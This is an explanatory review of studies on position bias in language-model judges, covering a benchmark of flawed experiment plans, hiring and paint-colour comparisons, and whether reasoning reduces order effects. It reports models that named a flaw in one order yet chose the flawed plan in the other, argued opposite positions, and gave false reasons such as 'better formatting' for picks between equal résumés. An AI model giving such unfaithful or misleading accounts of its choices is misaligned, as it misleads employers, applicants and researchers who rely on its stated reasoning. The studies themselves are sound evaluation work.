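Chatbot answers often differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether a judge's stated reason for preferring one is a good reason. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the right answer and the right reason are both known. Each of its 1,858 items pairs a plan for a machine learning experiment, reconstructed from a published paper, with a copy that contains one planted flaw. The researchers show the model each pair in both orders and ask it to pick the more methodologically sound plan and explain why.

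The researchers wanted to know whether models could take over some of the work of reviewing research, including AI safety research. They found that models often explained exactly what was wrong with the flawed plan when they saw the plans in one order, then chose that plan when the order was reversed.

### Building and checking the pairs

The plans come from 981 papers that three major machine learning conferences selected for talks or special mention between 2024 and 2026. Language models did most of the construction:

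1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores each paper on six criteria, such as whether it has a testable hypothesis. Papers with at least 8 points out of 12 go through.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 writes up an experiment from the paper as a plan, and further model calls check the plan against the paper.
3. Opus 4.6 edits a copy of the plan to introduce a single flaw. The median edit changes 2% of the text.
4. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 check the result. The edit must change the experiment that someone would actually run, a reader must be able to detect the flaw without the paper, and the wording must not give away which plan is the copy.

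One plan in a practice item for human reviewers has such a flaw. It adjusts a system's settings using the same data that is meant to test the system, which inflates the measured accuracy. The item also contains a phrase about following best practices, which sounds rigorous but changes nothing.

Opus 4.6 therefore helped write a test that it later took. It is unclear whether this made the items easier or harder for it.

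To check the flaws, 92 people with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 items, one reviewer to each. A reviewer first chose the sounder plan without knowing which was the original, then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was real and serious. The reviewers accepted 166 items, or 79%. But the sample contained extra items that strong models had failed, and the reviewers accepted fewer of those. Ebadian and colleagues corrected for this by sorting the benchmark into four groups, according to how many of the three strongest models in an earlier comparison had solved each item in both orders (none, one, two or all three). They then weighted each group's acceptance rate by its size:

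(290 × 52/79 + 229 × 32/43 + 376 × 44/47 + 963 × 38/41) ÷ 1,858 ≈ 86%

The 95% confidence interval is 81% to 91%. Reviewers who rejected an item usually agreed that the edit changed the method but thought the new method was a legitimate alternative. Perhaps 260 of the 1,858 items therefore have no clear right answer, and on those items, order may only be breaking a tie.

The flaws are not obvious to people either. Before learning which plan was the original, reviewers chose it in 123 of the 210 items and chose the flawed copy in 73. This isn't a fair measure of human skill, since the sample was unusually hard and reviewers could answer "unclear".

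### Accuracy in one order and in both

The benchmark reports both-orders accuracy (items right in both orders ÷ all items) alongside a more lenient measure that counts every answer separately:

per-order accuracy = correct answers in the two orders combined ÷ (2 × number of items)

Opus 4.6 has a per-order accuracy of about 66% and a both-orders accuracy of about 43%. On 100 items, each judged in both orders, it gives 200 answers, of which 132 are correct. The 43 items it gets right in both orders account for 86 of those. The other 46 correct answers come from 46 items it gets right in only one order, which leaves 11 items it gets wrong in both.

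| Judge | Per-order accuracy | Both-orders accuracy | Right in one order only | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first plan | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 66% | 43% | 46% | 11% |

The researchers themselves counted 871 items (46.9%) that the model got right in only one order. Since exactly one plan in each pair counts as right, this is also the flip rate. It is far higher than the rates of under 4% that Norman and colleagues measured for the same model on chatbot answers, probably in part because two nearly identical plans are harder to tell apart.

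Opus 5, released in July 2026 according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026), had a both-orders accuracy of 77.9%. Its flip rate was therefore at most 22.1%, less than half that of Opus 4.6.

Some of the flips could be random variation, because the researchers ran each order only once. A judge with no position bias and a 66% chance of being right on every item would get 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44%, right in both orders, which is close to Opus 4.6's result. But a real judge finds some items easier than others, and this raises the share it gets right in both orders. If the judge were certain of half the items and had a 32% chance on the rest, it would still average 66% in each order but would get 55% right in both. Chance could explain the whole result only if Opus 4.6 were about equally unsure of every item. That is hard to believe, because the set includes 963 items that three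 other models all solved in both orders and 290 that none of them solved in both orders. Ebadian and colleagues also report that Opus 4.6 had the strongest position bias of the models they tested.

The size of order effects varies widely in other studies of research judgments. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), a judge compared 180 pairs of research hypotheses. Repeating the comparisons in the same order changed none of its decisions, and reversing the order changed five. *Ideation Arena* (2026) tested 11 judges on research proposals. Ten of them kept their verdict on overall quality in 70.6% to 92.5% of comparisons after a swap, while GPT-4o kept its verdict in only 45.0%.

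### The reasons behind the correct answers

A model that always picked the first plan would be right whenever the original came first, so a correct answer may not depend on the flaw. To test this, Ebadian and colleagues took every item that a model got right in only one order and examined what it wrote in that order. Another model, Opus 4.7, read the answer, the thinking behind it and a description of the planted flaw. It counted the flaw as named only if the tested model had identified what was changed, what it was changed to and why that caused a problem. General worries about the same part of the plan did not count.

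| Model | Items right in one order only | Share of all items | Named the planted flaw in that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 871 | 47% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 605 | 33% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 563 | 30% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 523 | 28% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 435 | 23% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 14% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 14% | 86.4% |

Across all 19 models in the audit, the figure was 85.5%. In nearly all the other cases, the model had criticised the right part of the plan for a different reason. The choice of auditor made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 rechecked 80 cases in which Opus 4.7 had said the model named the flaw, and they agreed on 79 and 73 respectively. The audit did not include Opus 5 or the more expensive Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called its most capable generally available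 model.

Opus 4.6 named the flaw in 801 of its 871 cases, and in all 801 it chose the flawed plan when the order changed. Ties cannot explain most of the 871 cases, because even if they included all 260 or so doubtful items, about 610 items with a clear right answer would remain. Opus 4.6 also named the flaw more often than Haiku 4.5 did but flipped more often, so an ability to recognise flaws does not guarantee stable choices.

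Ebadian and colleagues conclude that the models are usually doing more than choosing the original because it comes first. The audit shows that the models understood the flaw well enough to describe it, but it is weaker evidence that the flaw decided the choice. The two plans are the same apart from a small edit, so a model that already leaned towards the first plan and was looking for something wrong with the second would probably find the planted flaw too, and criticise it correctly, even though the flaw had not caused its preference.

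### A red flag that becomes a strength

The researchers also read what models wrote when choosing the flawed plan, and sorted the mistakes into seven categories. Sometimes a model relied on its memory of the original paper, took common practice as proof of soundness, or repeated the flawed plan's own justification for the change. Models also treated extra detail as a sign of rigour, which favours carefully described flaws.

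One category, "self-contradicting arguments", covers cases in which a model identifies the flaw in one order or setting and argues the opposite in another. In the example the researchers give, a plan contains an exclusion rule, which determines what to leave out of the experiment. The model treats this rule as a red flag when the plans are in one order and as a strength when they are swapped.

It is easy to find opposite reasons for judging the same experiment plan because many design decisions involve a trade-off. Suppose researchers train models on fewer and fewer types of task to see how well they handle types that weren't in the training data. The researchers can keep the total amount of data fixed, which increases the data for each remaining type, or keep the data per type fixed, which shrinks the total. A critic could correctly object to either plan that something other than the number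 of types has changed. The verdict depends on which change the critic considers worse.

The order of the plans may influence how much weight a model gives each reason. If it does, the model's explanation would be unfaithful even if every reason it cited were true and relevant.

Another experiment supports the idea that models often know about a flaw and give it too little weight. Ebadian and colleagues took 896 items that at least one of three strong models had failed, and told Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one plan contained a deliberate flaw. Both models' both-orders accuracy rose, and it rose further when the prompt named the type of flaw. Opus 4.7 also improved when the prompt included separate reviews of the two plans, which sorted criticisms by severity without revealing that either plan had been tampered with. Both-orders accuracy can rise because a model flips less often or because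 it gets fewer items wrong both times, so these gains do not show how much the position bias decreased.

Even when a model chose the right plan both times, the order affected its stated confidence and how long it thought. A flip rate doesn't capture these effects because it only counts changed verdicts.

### Mentions of order

The study did not measure how often the models acknowledged the plans' order. The audit labelled explanations only by whether the model named the flaw, criticised the same part of the plan for another reason, found a different flaw, or found nothing. An explanation that named the flaw and admitted a preference for the first plan would have received the same label as one that only named the flaw. The appendices include the prompts and counts but no complete rationales, so readers cannot check for such admissions.

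Under the standard prompt, the model has to analyse the methodological strengths and weaknesses of both plans, then give its choice and a confidence level. The prompt doesn't mention order, even to warn against its influence, so a model would have had to raise the subject unprompted.

The audit also covered only explanations from the order in which the model chose correctly. Explanations from the other order would be more revealing because they could show how often a model noticed the flaw and excused it, praised it, or missed it. Without them, nobody can say how common self-contradiction is among the 801 cases. Because the first plan was always labeled "Design A", some of the position bias may be a preference for the letter A.

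### Longer thinking and separate scores

Ebadian and colleagues gave models more time to think on 1,000 of the pairs. Both-orders accuracy rose with the amount of text each model generated, though the gains shrank at higher settings. The choice of model mattered more. Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most of the others at their best.

They also removed order effects by having models score each plan alone, from 0 to 100. Each model scored every plan three times, and an item counted as correct if the original plan had the higher average, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 50%, as it does for per-order accuracy, so the two measures can be compared.

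Every model did worse when it scored each plan separately, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 was still the best, at 68.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.6%. A model that sees only one plan has to notice the flaw without a second plan to compare it with. Opus 4.6's score fell the least, which is consistent with it having the most to gain from removing order effects. Whether a model solved an item with one method only weakly predicted whether it solved it with the other, so separate scores are a poor guide to which of its paired verdicts to trust.

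## Choosing between job applicants and between paint colours

An employer choosing between two good applicants has no known right answer to check a model's choice against. If the model changes its pick when the applicants' order is swapped, it may have rated them equally and the order decided the pick (tie-breaking), or it may have rated one higher and the order overrode that rating (distortion). Tie-breaking does the employer little harm, although it is unfair to the applicant in the less favoured position. Distortion is worse, because the employer can end up with the applicant the model rated lower.

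In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tried to tell the two apart. Their main tests used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all small models that are now old.

### From first place to last as quality falls

In one task the models compared résumés, and in another they compared paint colours for a child's room. The résumés were for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and estate agents, at four levels of quality from "best" to "weak". The colours also had four levels, which for GPT-4o-mini ran from pale blues such as "aqua mist" down to near-blacks such as "onyx" and "obsidian". Colours carry few associations with gender or race, so they make it easier to isolate the effect of position.

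The models compared two options of the same level at a time, in both orders. The table shows how often they picked whichever option came first, at temperature 1, a setting that makes the output fairly random. A model without position bias would score about 50% everywhere.

| Task and model | Highest level | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
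| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| Colours, GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Colours, Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Colours, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Colours, Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

All the models favoured the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, though they switched at different levels of quality. Label bias cannot explain the colour results, because the prompt named the two colours without letters or numbers. The last row comes from a repeat of the colour test on a larger model, so the pattern is not limited to small models.

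Averaging over all four levels would hide much of this. Llama 3 8B favoured one position by at least four to one at every level, but the favoured position was not always the same. Overall, it picked the first résumé about 43% of the time, which looks like a mild recency bias.

These percentages do not show how often order matters in ordinary hiring, because Yin and colleagues chose pairs in which the model did not consistently prefer either option. The link with quality also rests on few examples. At each quality level, they tested only one pair of colours per model, so something else about those colours, such as how dark they were, could have caused the shift. The résumé results are more convincing because they combine four professions.

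With three options, the models again favoured the first when all were good and later ones when they were poor, but in some cases they favoured the middle one. GPT-4o-mini picked the middle résumé 82% to 92% of the time at the three lower levels. At temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer, GPT-4o-mini picked the middle colour every time at the third level. Llama 3 8B never picked the middle one of its second-level colours, and chose the first and last equally often.

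Yin and colleagues consider the bias towards the middle option new in both humans and machines, though people have also favoured the middle in some experiments. To explain why the preferred position changes with the quality of the options, they suggest that a model compares each option with a standard learned in training, overrating those above it and underrating those below. If this affects the first option most, being listed first would help a good option and hurt a poor one. They acknowledge that this does not explain the preference for the middle.

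### Finding a preference that order hides

At temperature 0, a tie and a weak preference can look the same, because in both cases the model picks whichever option is in the favoured place. Yin and colleagues therefore repeated each comparison hundreds of times at temperature 1, using each order equally often, and sorted the results into three types.

| Type | Temperature 0, both orders | Temperature 1, both orders |
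|---|---|---|
| Robust preference | The same option wins in both | That option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile preference | The same place wins in both | One option wins more than half the time |
| Indifference | The same place wins in both | Each option wins half the time |

In their example of why randomness helps, a hypothetical model gives blue a value of 5 and green a value of 5.1, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first.

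1. Without randomness, blue wins when it is first (5.2 against 5.1), and green wins when it is first (5.3 against 5). The model seems to have no preference.
2. Now add a random amount between −0.4 and +0.4 to the first option's value, with every amount equally likely.
3. When blue is first, it wins unless the random amount is below −0.1. The chance of winning is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%.
4. When green is first, it wins unless the random amount is below −0.3. The chance is 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%.
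5. Green therefore wins 37.5% of the time in one order and 87.5% in the other, an average of 62.5%. The model prefers green after all, and order was overturning that preference whenever blue came first.

In the real tests, all 12 colour pairs looked like ties at temperature 0. After 600 comparisons of each pair at temperature 1, eight showed a statistically significant preference. Five of these preferences were slight, with the favoured colour chosen 54% to 56% of the time. The other three were clearer, at 61% to 65%, and included Claude 3 Haiku's preference for black over hot pink. Five of the 12 résumé pairs also showed a preference, the strongest being for a résumé chosen 66% of the time.

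The method can miss a preference if the bonus is too large. With a bonus of 0.6 in the example, the first colour would always win, because even the most unfavourable random amount would leave it ahead. Each colour would then win exactly half the time, and the model would be classed as indifferent even though it valued green more. This may have happened with some résumés. GPT-4o-mini picked the first of the "best" résumés every time, even at temperature 1, so a 50/50 split was inevitable and doesn't show whether it had a preference.

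The opposite mistake is also possible. If one colour gains more than the other from the favoured position, it will win more than half the time even if the model doesn't prefer it. Averaging a judge's scores over both orders can leave some bias behind for the same reason. So the tests are good evidence that order does more than break ties, but they are less reliable for classifying a particular pair.

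The preferences are also the model's own, and most are weak. An employer would care more about whether order can make a model reject an applicant who is better by some outside standard. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this in *Can AI Judge You?* with résumés for 14 jobs in India. They started with a résumé that met every requirement, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew which version was stronger. All four open models they tested, which are much newer than the three above, picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The gap was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

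When the stronger résumé came first, those two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but this does not follow, because the models could also declare a tie. Either way, the better applicant lost an advantage because of the order. In lists of four, the strongest résumé was the most likely to be chosen overall, but its chances fell the nearer it was to the top.

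### Position compared with gender

Most audits of hiring models look for bias by gender or race. Yin and colleagues compared the effects of gender and position by pairing men's and women's names on the same résumés and testing both orders. The models chose the woman about 55% to 61% of the time and the candidate in the favoured position 84% to 93% of the time. (The main text gives 72.3% for Llama 3 8B, but the results for the separate quality levels support the appendix's 86.5%.) In one case, gender mattered more. With the "best" résumés, Claude 3 Haiku chose the woman 71% of the time and the first candidate 55% of the time.

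The position and gender biases also interacted. GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the second of two "good" résumés, but it chose a woman listed first 40.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a man. With "weak" résumés, it always chose the second candidate, so gender could not affect the choice.

Particular names also affected the choices, although the researchers had picked common names with similar ethnic associations. In comparisons of three résumés, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" 62 times and "Nicole Harris" 8 times, whereas an even share would have been 32 wins per name.

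*Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) reports a broader test of 22 models. Each model was given a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and had to pick the better-qualified candidate. The test covered 70 professions and produced about 30,700 usable decisions. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first candidate 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one models significantly favoured the first candidate, and one, a Gemini reasoning model, favoured the second.

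Rozado showed each pair of CVs twice with the names swapped, to measure the effect of gender, but does not describe swapping the order of the CVs in this test. The position bias is therefore visible only in the totals, as it was with the stockings. The net lean of 27 points still suggests that swapping the order would have changed at least 27% of the choices.

In a separate test, Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and swapped their order. The models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time, so label bias was much weaker than position bias. When the models rated the CVs one at a time, the average rating was about 8.6 out of 10. A preference for the CV listed first when CVs are highly rated is consistent with the pattern Yin and colleagues found, though Rozado did not vary CV quality.

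Order bias may also depend on what the choice is for. In a follow-up with 20 models, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) compared decisions that benefit the person chosen, such as promotions and mortgages, with decisions that harm them, such as layoffs and evictions. The models chose the person listed first 57.2% of the time when the decision was beneficial. Order had little or no effect when the decision was harmful.

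None of this work shows how the models explained the effect of order. Yin and colleagues told the models to give only a name or a colour. Rozado's 22 models did write long answers about which candidate was better qualified, but a second model extracted the chosen name from each answer, and Rozado did not analyse the rest. *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025), a blog post, describes the answers as articulate and superficially logical, but not grounded in principled reasoning. This is a general impression, and the post does not count which reasons the answers cited or whether any mentioned order, though the answers would allow such a count.

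### Letting the model decline to choose

When a model must choose between equal candidates, it has little basis for choosing except irrelevant details such as order. An obvious remedy is to let it declare a tie.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested how five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, ranked sets of four applications for jobs, loans or urgent medical care. The models could rank candidates as tied. In some sets, the applications were identical except for a name or an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. The models tied all four candidates in every one of these sets, so order had no effect. In other sets, the applications varied in quality, and the models never tied all four candidates. In these sets, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 places, equivalent to moving up one place in about one list in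 nine.

The position effect was small but at least comparable to any race or gender effect the study detected. The measurements were too imprecise to show that it was larger. Allowing ties therefore did not remove position bias between unequal candidates, although the remaining bias was far weaker than in older models' forced choices. The study had no version without ties, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from allowing them and how much from better models.

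The models may have tied candidates with identical applications every time because the content was the same, because they recognised a test, or both. When asked to say in their own words what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Identical content and an obvious test always occurred together, so Vohra and Ravikiran could not separate their effects.

To make the task less obvious, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, reworded one copy of each résumé while keeping its qualifications the same. They then added names, awards or memberships that signalled race and gender. A good screener should decline to choose between equally qualified candidates but pick the better one when qualifications differ. The table shows results for software engineering jobs.

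| Model | Declined to choose between equals | Picked the better candidate | Declined although one was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 74% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 96% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 94% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 94% | 6% |

Declining to choose protects equal candidates from an arbitrary decision. GPT-5 picked a winner in only 2% of the equal pairs, so order could have decided at most 2% of them. But a high rate of declining does not necessarily mean that a model can tell equal candidates from unequal ones. Llama 3.3 70B also declined in about a quarter of the pairs where one candidate was better. When the candidates differed by only one qualification, it picked the better one in half the pairs or fewer.

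The rates also depended on how the request was worded. When a language model rephrased the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to choose between equals 72% of the time, down from 95%. When a human rephrased it, Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 37% to 89%. An employer would need to test the exact prompt it planned to use.

Castleman and colleagues put the résumés in random order but did not report results by position, so their study shows only how often order could have determined the choice. Zarei and colleagues measured the effect of order directly in judges of news summaries, and found that adding an "Equal" option often made the verdicts from the two orders disagree more. A tie option seems to work best when a model can see that the candidates are the same, and less well when it has to judge whether they are similar enough to count as equal.

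Another simple remedy is to warn the model not to favour the first candidate. No résumé study seems to have tested the same prompt with and without this warning. In other tasks, LLM judges given such an instruction still often changed their choice when the order was swapped.

### The same candidate twice

Two candidates with the same attributes would be a closer match to the identical stockings. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted a 1946 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who found that people's impressions of a person depend more on the traits they hear first. The models had to invite one of two candidates to an interview. Both had the same six traits, three good and three bad, but one description began with the good traits and the other with the bad. A typical candidate was humorous, strong and important, but restrained, ungenerous and unreliable.

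| Response over 200 pairs | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the candidate with good traits first | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Chose the candidate with bad traits first | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Expressed no preference | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Refused | 1.5% | 0% | 100% |

Claude was told to answer only "A" or "B", but it refused every time. It explained that the candidates had "exactly the same characteristics (just listed in a different order)" and asked for more information. Models rarely mention order when they explain themselves. Claude did so here, but as a difference that should not matter, and it did not report being influenced by it.

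The order here is also the order of traits within a description rather than a candidate's place in the list. Hämäläinen randomised which description was Candidate A but did not report how often each model chose A. Gemini's even split could therefore hide a strong position bias, because a model that chose Candidate A nearly every time would still pick each type of description about equally often.

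Claude recognised that two candidates were the same, but the order of their traits still affected its ratings. In a second experiment, the models saw one description at a time and rated it from 1 to 5. Claude gave both versions the same rating in 77.5% of pairs. It rated the version with the bad traits first higher in 17.5% (35 pairs) and the version with the good traits first higher in 5% (10 pairs), a split too uneven to be random variation. Gemini rated the version with the bad traits first higher in 118 pairs and the other version higher in 3.

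Neither experiment shows what reasons a model gives for choosing one of two identical candidates, because the models that chose were told to give only a letter or a number. Castleman and colleagues collected and read brief justifications for choices between equally qualified candidates. They found that models sometimes acknowledged that the qualifications were equal and then gave a false reason for the choice, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formatting. They do not say how often this happened. It is also unclear whether order caused those choices, since the résumés also differed in wording and in signals of race and gender.

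No study seems to have forced models to choose between fully identical options in both orders and recorded their reasons. Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately left out a version that disallowed ties, because a forced ranking of identical applications would be arbitrary apart from any effect of position. That arbitrariness would be useful for testing explanations. If a model said it picked one of two identical applications for its better qualifications, a reader could tell that the reason was false without seeing the model's choice in the other order.

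## Models that reason before they choose

Many newer models write a long chain of thought before answering, and some have a "thinking mode" that users can switch on or off. Reasoning could reduce position bias by helping a model find a real difference between the options, so that their order no longer affects its choice. But the model could also just write a longer argument for whichever option it favoured from the start. Some experiments found less bias with reasoning and others found more.

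### Evidence that reasoning helps

When Li and colleagues asked ordinary models to think step by step about English multiple-choice questions, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions for the correct answer narrowed in six of eight models. In their tests of thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy became more even across the four positions. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already nearly even without thinking mode, so the model had little room to improve, and its overall score fell slightly.

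The conclusion that thinking models are "almost immune" to position bias rests mainly on one model, and the results appear in graphs without exact figures. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not always help. When GPT-5.2 saw five worked examples, its gap was 2.2 points if the examples gave only answers and 8.1 points if they included reasoning.

In a second test, Li and colleagues gave the models 20 documents and moved the one containing the answer between five positions. DeepSeek's accuracy again varied less with position when thinking mode was on. To find out why, the researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 cases and missed the most relevant document in 18. They could not explain the other 22. Thinking therefore seems to have helped partly by improving how the model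 read the documents, though the researchers chose these questions because the model scored better overall, not because the document's position had affected its answer.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured flips directly by having a small model, Qwen3-4B, judge pairs of answers in both orders, with thinking on and off. One answer in each pair was known to be better.

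| Type of question | Flip rate, thinking off | Flip rate, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.8% | 4.8% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 27.2% | 20.0% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 11.1% | 6.6% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 23.6% | 3.6% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Flips decreased most on the reasoning questions, where thinking also improved accuracy most. Thinking may therefore leave the bias unchanged and only reduce the number of questions it affects. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60% of questions and picks the first option on the rest. If reasoning raises that share to 90%, order determines 10% of its answers instead of 40%, but the model still picks the first option whenever it can't work out the answer.

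Thinking helped the judge solve more pairs, but order mattered about as much on those it still could not solve. The share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders equals its accuracy minus half its flip rate, because a judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other. On the reasoning questions, this share rose from about 65% without thinking to 94% with it, and flips made up about two-thirds of the remaining pairs both times. On the hard chat questions, flips rose from about half of the remaining pairs to nearly two-thirds. These figures, calculated from the table, are estimates because the accuracy figures cover the whole benchmark and the flip rates cover a sample of 1,000 pairs.

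### Evidence that it does not

It is rarely possible to prove that one essay is better than another. The developers of pairwiseLLM, a software package for comparing pieces of writing, had several models compare all 190 pairs of 20 short samples, in both orders. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* reports how often the same sample won in both orders and how often the sample shown first won overall. These two figures give the number of flips toward the first position and toward the second. The table shows the results for the first of five prompts.

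| Model | Flips, thinking off | To first place / to second | Flips, thinking on | To first place / to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 14 / 8 | 18 | 6 / 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 11 / 9 | 13 | 6 / 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 0 / 22 | 22 | 1 / 21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14 | 2 / 12 | 27 | 0 / 27 |

GPT-5.1 flipped almost twice as often with thinking on, and all 27 flips favoured the second sample, so random variation cannot explain them. Thinking made no difference to Opus 4.5's strong recency bias. DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons, flipped on 31 pairs and favoured the first sample in 30 of them. The prompt told every model not to default to the first sample.

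The Claude models ran at temperature 0 without thinking and at temperature 1 with it. The higher temperature could have added some random flips and hidden part of any benefit from thinking. GPT-5.1 ran only at a low reasoning setting, so more reasoning might have produced a different result.

Reasoning did not reliably prevent order effects within a scoring rubric either. Both GPT-OSS judges tested by Xu and colleagues reason before answering, but only the larger one chose nearly evenly across positions. On a set of human-written stories, the smaller one favoured the first position slightly more strongly than Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning switched off, favoured the last.

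Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a larger bias with reasoning in all four of the small models they tested this way. The models chose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk. Buchanan and Foster measured position bias in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance and larger numbers mean greater certainty:

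1. Suppose a model favours portfolio X over portfolio Y by *d* and adds a bonus *α* to whichever comes first.
2. With X first, the log-odds of choosing the first portfolio are *α* + *d*.
3. With Y first, they are *α* − *d*.
4. The average of the two is *α*, so the preference cancels out and only the bias remains.

A positive *α* means a bias towards the first portfolio. That portfolio was always labelled "A", so *α* includes any label bias. The last two columns give the chance of choosing the first of two equally attractive portfolios, which is 1 / (1 + e^−*α*) at temperature 1.

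| Model | *α*, no reasoning | *α*, with reasoning | Chance of choosing the first, no reasoning | Chance, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 | 58% | 24% |

These percentages may exaggerate the effect. Once a model has argued for a portfolio, it usually gives one letter nearly all the probability, so its log-odds can be extreme. Suppose they are always +10 or −10. A pair on which the same portfolio wins in both orders averages 0, and a pair on which the first portfolio wins both times averages 10. If 20% of pairs are of the second kind and the rest are consistent, *α* is 2, although order changed the choice on only a fifth of pairs. Buchanan and Foster do not give flip rates with reasoning, so *α* may have risen while the number of flips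 stayed the same or fell. The reversal in Qwen3 8B is harder to explain this way, because greater certainty alone cannot change the direction of a bias.

### Why the results conflict

The type of task explains these mixed results better than model size does. Thinking made a 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent but made GPT-5.1, a leading model at the time, less consistent. The clearest gains came on questions with a right answer that a model can work out. When one portfolio has a higher return and the other a lower risk, a model cannot work out which is correct, because the answer depends on how much risk the investor will accept, and it can argue well for either.

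The Qwen3 results also suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the task. Qwen3-4B flipped much less with thinking when judging answers to reasoning questions, but Qwen3-8B showed a larger bias with reasoning when choosing portfolios. However, the two studies also used different prompts and measures.

Buchanan and Foster's results without reasoning show how much the effect of order can depend on the task. They tested seven models on three kinds of portfolio pair. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, the models picked it in all 1,260 choices, regardless of order. Order decided 14% of pairs when the models had to trade return against risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive to the model. Testing the same three kinds of pair with reasoning would show whether reasoning helps only when one option is plainly better, but the published test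 with reasoning combines its results into a single figure per model.

Difficulty complicates this explanation, because if the model can't find a question's right answer, reasoning about it may be no more useful than reasoning about a matter of taste. In the study by Ebadian and colleagues, for instance, the experiment plans had a better and a worse version, yet the gains from longer thinking shrank at higher settings.

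### Long reasoning as a symptom

Some researchers look for a correlation between the length of a model's reasoning and its bias. A correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other, because hard questions can make a model both reason longer and rely more on order. The order may also affect how long the model reasons, as it did when models judged experiment plans.

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) compared models' immediate guesses with the answers they reached by reasoning. Reasoning that moved further from the first guess was at least 21% longer. On a Chinese character-counting task, for example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 736 tokens in the half of cases where it moved further from its first guess and 557 in the other half. A long chain of thought can therefore be a sign that a model is working against its first guess. If that guess came from the order of the options, long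 reasoning would correlate with position bias even if the reasoning helped correct the bias.

*Value Leakage* (2026) examined how models' own values influence their numerical estimates. In most of the models, longer reasoning went with less bias. But most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavoured. *Value Leakage* therefore warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias.

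Long reasoning is also a stronger sign of error in some models than in others. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on maths problems peaked at 93.3% for solutions of moderate length and fell to 44.4% for the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4% of its longest tenth right, only a few points below its best. If DeepSeek-R1 writes most when it can't solve a problem, its longest answers may show the most position bias, while Qwen's may not.

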